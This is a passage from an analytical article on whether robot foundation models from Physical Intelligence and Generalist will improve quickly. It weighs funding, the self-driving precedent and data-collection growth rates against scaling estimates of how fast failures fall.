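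Other developers avoid giving dates. According to Exame, Sergey Levine told TechCrunch in April that Physical Intelligence's work was going faster than expected and that there was good reason for optimism, but Exame expects π0.7 to remain in testing for a long time. When Generalist announced GEN-1, it said it expected the next generation of models to master more complex tasks and to need less data for each one, but gave no timetable. GEN-1.5 has since learned simple tasks from minutes or seconds of data, which bears out the prediction about data. The GEN-1.5 announcement contains no results that confirm the prediction about more complex tasks.

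### The case for faster progress

Optimists can reasonably object that all of these precedents come from a time when robot developers had little data, little money and no general models to build on. A 2016 forecast about laundry could not have accounted for vision-language models. Forecasters who relied on robotics' slow past would also have missed the improvement from π0 to π0.7.

Funding for robotics companies has grown. Generalist had raised about $140 million before a $400 million round in June 2026, according to Sacra's *Generalist*. Radical Ventures led that round and two months later presented GEN-1.5 as a "parallel milestone" to GPT-3. According to Exame, Physical Intelligence was worth $5.6 billion at the time of π0.7, just over a quarter of the valuation in the October talks that Dina reported. Even if investors are wrong about the models, their money pays for recordings and computing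 power that earlier roboticists never had.

Self-driving shows that heavy spending doesn't guarantee progress. Companies had spent about $100 billion on it by 2022, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, and most of them had nothing to offer passengers. Robot developers would have to show that spending produces progress more reliably in their field, and the scaling experiments are the best reason to think it does.

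Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025 and over 500,000 in April 2026. If the collection keeps doubling about every five and a half months, it will be ten times its April 2026 size by around October 2027. With the exponent of 0.3 estimated from Xiaomi's robot tests, ten times the data would roughly halve the failures.

Those two totals fit a constant rate of collection almost as well as exponential growth. Generalist AI was already adding over 10,000 hours a week in November, and at that rate the total would have reached about 480,000 by April. If it continues to add 10,000 hours a week, collecting ten times its April total will take until late 2034. Failures would then take more than eight years to halve, instead of 18 months. Generalist says its collection is accelerating, and the April total is slightly higher than a constant rate would give, but the difference is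 too small to show whether growth is exponential.

Collecting data is probably slower than training on it. Generalist AI said in November that its systems could process 6.85 years of recorded experience per day of training. At that speed, a model could go through all 270,000 hours in under five days, so the company could train on a much larger dataset if it had one.

Even the faster of the two estimates has failures halving every 18 months, whereas the extrapolation from GEN-0 and GEN-1 assumed they would halve every month. For failures to keep falling at close to the monthly rate, nearly all of the improvement would have to come from better methods, better general models or better use of each recording. Language models have benefited from all three, and robotics may well too. But a forecaster can't predict when those gains will come from hours or dollars alone, and nobody has yet published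 a series of robot results long enough to estimate the timing.
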